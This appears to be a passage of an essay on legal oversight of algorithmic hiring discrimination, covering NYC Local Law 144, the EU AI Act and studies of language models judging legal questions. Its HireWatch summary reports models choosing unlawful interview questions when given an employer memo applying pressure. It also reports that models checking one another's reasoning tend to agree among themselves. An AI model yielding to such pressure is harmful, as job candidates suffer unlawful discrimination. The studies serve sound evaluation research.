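New York City requires employers to publish test results for hiring and promotion software but sets no pass mark. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in these decisions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must tell candidates about the tool and publish its impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. An impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. A ratio of 0.3 would not breach the law as long as the employer published it.

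Few employers seem to have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. These figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because an employer that decides its software does not "substantially assist" anyone has nothing to publish, and outsiders cannot check that decision. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Perhaps the tools were good, or perhaps employers with worse figures concluded that the law did not apply to them.

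Enforcement has been weak as well. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Calculating an impact ratio is easy to automate, but people still have to decide which tools the law covers and notice when a report is missing.

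The EU's AI Act places wider duties on the providers of high-risk systems. They must examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. They must also design the system so that people can oversee it, and keep monitoring it once it is on the market. According to Grazioso and colleagues, the July 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation.

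The EU AI Act requires providers to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but discrimination law sets no numerical threshold for identifying them. Technical standards may fill part of the gap. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been drafting one on the concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, regulators will presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding requirements of the Act. That presumption does not cover the non-discrimination directives, so a provider's customer could still lose a discrimination case even if the provider followed the standard in full.

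### How algorithms can make detection easier

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms can make discrimination much easier to prove, whereas all these proposals treat them as a threat to equal treatment. A manager accused of discrimination can usually offer a respectable reason for rejecting someone, and may sincerely believe it. An algorithm's developers must explicitly choose which outcome to predict, which features to include and which past cases to train it on. If they keep records of these choices, an outsider can examine each one and run the algorithm again with different inputs.

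In the American health-care program, for example, researchers could trace the disparity to a single decision, the use of cost to represent illness, and test a replacement on the same patients. Nobody could do that with a thousand doctors who each had a vague sense of which patients needed extra help. Zuiderveen Borgesius adds that an algorithm may expose discrimination that already existed, and that it should be compared with the decisions people actually make rather than with an ideal world without discrimination.

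Auditors can also examine how a model reached its decisions. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the two effects cancel out and the selection rates look equal. To detect this, auditors can use a second program to predict each person's group solely from how much each feature contributed to the decision. If the predictions are better than chance, the contributions differ between groups. That difference is not necessarily unlawful. If women and men have different amounts of experience, for example, the contributions will differ even if the model gives everyone one point per year of experience.

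Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein stress that the optimistic argument depends on access. Obermeyer and colleagues had a hospital's full records, but a rejected applicant has only a rejection email. According to Grazioso and colleagues, the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that data protection law entitles people to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind an automated decision about them, in enough detail to contest it. However, this explanation does not give claimants other people's results to compare with their own. Algorithms therefore help investigators who can see the records detect discrimination, but make it harder for the people affected to notice.

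### Language models as assessors

Today's language models can read the directives, the judgments and the employer's files, and write a reasoned opinion on whether a rule is justified. This makes part of Wachter and colleagues' 2020 argument out of date. They wrote when automating fairness mostly meant putting a formula into software, and they argued that AI has no common-sense understanding of equality in context and cannot take account of local political and social conditions.

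Studies in which a language model decides discrimination claims are hard to find. *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024) supports research on predicting the outcomes of UK employment tribunal cases, which is a different task from deciding who should win. The closest work from 2025 and 2026 tests models in other areas of law or on smaller parts of deciding a claim.

In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal and found that, unlike professional judges, it followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant seemed. A second experiment, reported in *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), is more relevant because it compares a fixed rule with an open-ended standard. A woman had suffered $750,000 worth of pain and other non-financial harm in a car accident. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law did not, so the judge had to decide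 which state's law applied. In half of the cases, a rule required the judge to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. In the other half, a standard required the judge to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the designers intended to mean the state where both parties lived.

GPT-5 gave the intended answer in all 200 runs, under both the rule and the standard, and did so again when the researchers changed the instructions. The 61 federal judges who had done the same exercise gave that answer 52 percent of the time. Among the other models, Gemini 3 Pro scored 100 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92 percent and Llama 4 Maverick 75 percent. GPT-4.1 scored 50 percent because it always applied the standard correctly but never the rule. Posner and Saran cite research in which earlier models sometimes changed their answers when asked the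 same legal question again, one of them in up to half of the cases.

GPT-5's perfect score may not mean that it outperformed the judges. Posner and Saran doubt that the standard had only one right answer, since the legal materials allowed a judge to give weight to other connections with a state. The judges applied the law without a cap in 69 percent of their cases, although it was the intended answer in only 54 percent. Some of them may have used the freedom in the standard to compensate a badly injured woman in full. If that was legitimate, the score mainly measures agreement with the designers of the experiment. Proportionality in discrimination law leaves judges at least as much freedom.

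Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) tested proportionality directly in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, though in cases about free expression. They gave GPT-5.4 the facts of 22 recent cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked whether the state had violated that right. Depending on the instructions, its answers matched the Court's in 77 to 82 percent of cases. Always answering "violation" would have scored 77 percent, so the model's best result was one case better than that.

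Three law students also rated the reasoning. GPT-5.4 nearly always went through the right steps, but its treatment of proportionality was often shallow. In a case about printouts sent to a Turkish prisoner, the Court accepted that staff could not reasonably check large numbers of loose pages for hidden messages. The model missed this. It also reached a vague conclusion on whether the restriction had a legal basis, partly because it was not given the parties' submissions, which showed that they agreed on this. The sample is small and OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the results do not show that language models cannot assess proportionality.

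Asking other models to check the work might not help. When Raina and colleagues had three models rate the same reasoning, the models' ratings agreed with one another much more than with the students' average. Several models could therefore all approve the same poor judgment.

Two studies concern discrimination law. In the first, *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions on when American law lets people treat groups differently. In one example, the correct answer is that a synagogue hiring an executive director may consider only Reform Jews. They tested ten models on this set and seven others, and found that models often fail to recognise when a difference between groups matters, and that common methods for reducing bias can make this worse. A model trained to treat all groups alike may therefore be a poor judge of discrimination.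 However, each legal question in the test has one correct answer, unlike most disputed claims.

*HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) had 18 models choose 25 interview questions from a list of 200, of which 50 were unlawful under American employment law. With only a job description, no model chose more than 6.6 percent unlawful questions on average. The study then added a memo, for example one in which the company's insurer insisted on candidates without pre-existing conditions. With some memos, the worst models chose more than 40 percent unlawful questions, compared with the 25 percent expected from choosing at random. Newer models resisted much better. With the insurer's memo, GPT-4o-mini chose 41.7 percent unlawful questions and GPT-5.4 only 0.6 percent. Telling the models to obey the law reduced violations but did not eliminate them. Pressure also affected human resources staff,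 though less than it affected several of the models.

Language models reduce the problem of missing information because they can read thousands of pages, find an inconsistent explanation in an employer's emails and list the documents a claimant should request. They cannot supply facts that nobody recorded, such as how a rejected applicant would have performed.

Language models also change what automation can do with questions that data cannot settle. A formula needs someone to fix the weights in advance, whereas a language model can weigh a woman's pension against a shop's staffing needs and explain its answer. The quality of that answer is hard to judge. Past judgments are the obvious standard, but they are inconsistent, and a model that matched them perfectly would also repeat *Parris*. A fairer test would give several judges and a model the same files from discrimination cases that the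 model had not seen in training. If the judges disagreed with one another in 20 of 100 cases, the model could agree with all of them in at most 80.

Consistency also has a drawback. If 50 judges decide similar claims, some will misread the law, and others may correct them on appeal. A single model that misapplies *Jyske Finans* would repeat the mistake in every claim about country of birth until somebody noticed.

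Even a model that reasons well lacks the authority to decide cases. Posner and Saran doubt that voters or politicians would accept judgment by a machine they cannot influence the way they influence courts, through appointments. A legislature could still delegate some decisions. For instance, it could let a model decide small claims first and give both sides the right to a human judge. It would have to settle who chooses the model, who may change it and who writes its instructions. The *HireWatch* results are a good reason not to let the employer write the instructions.
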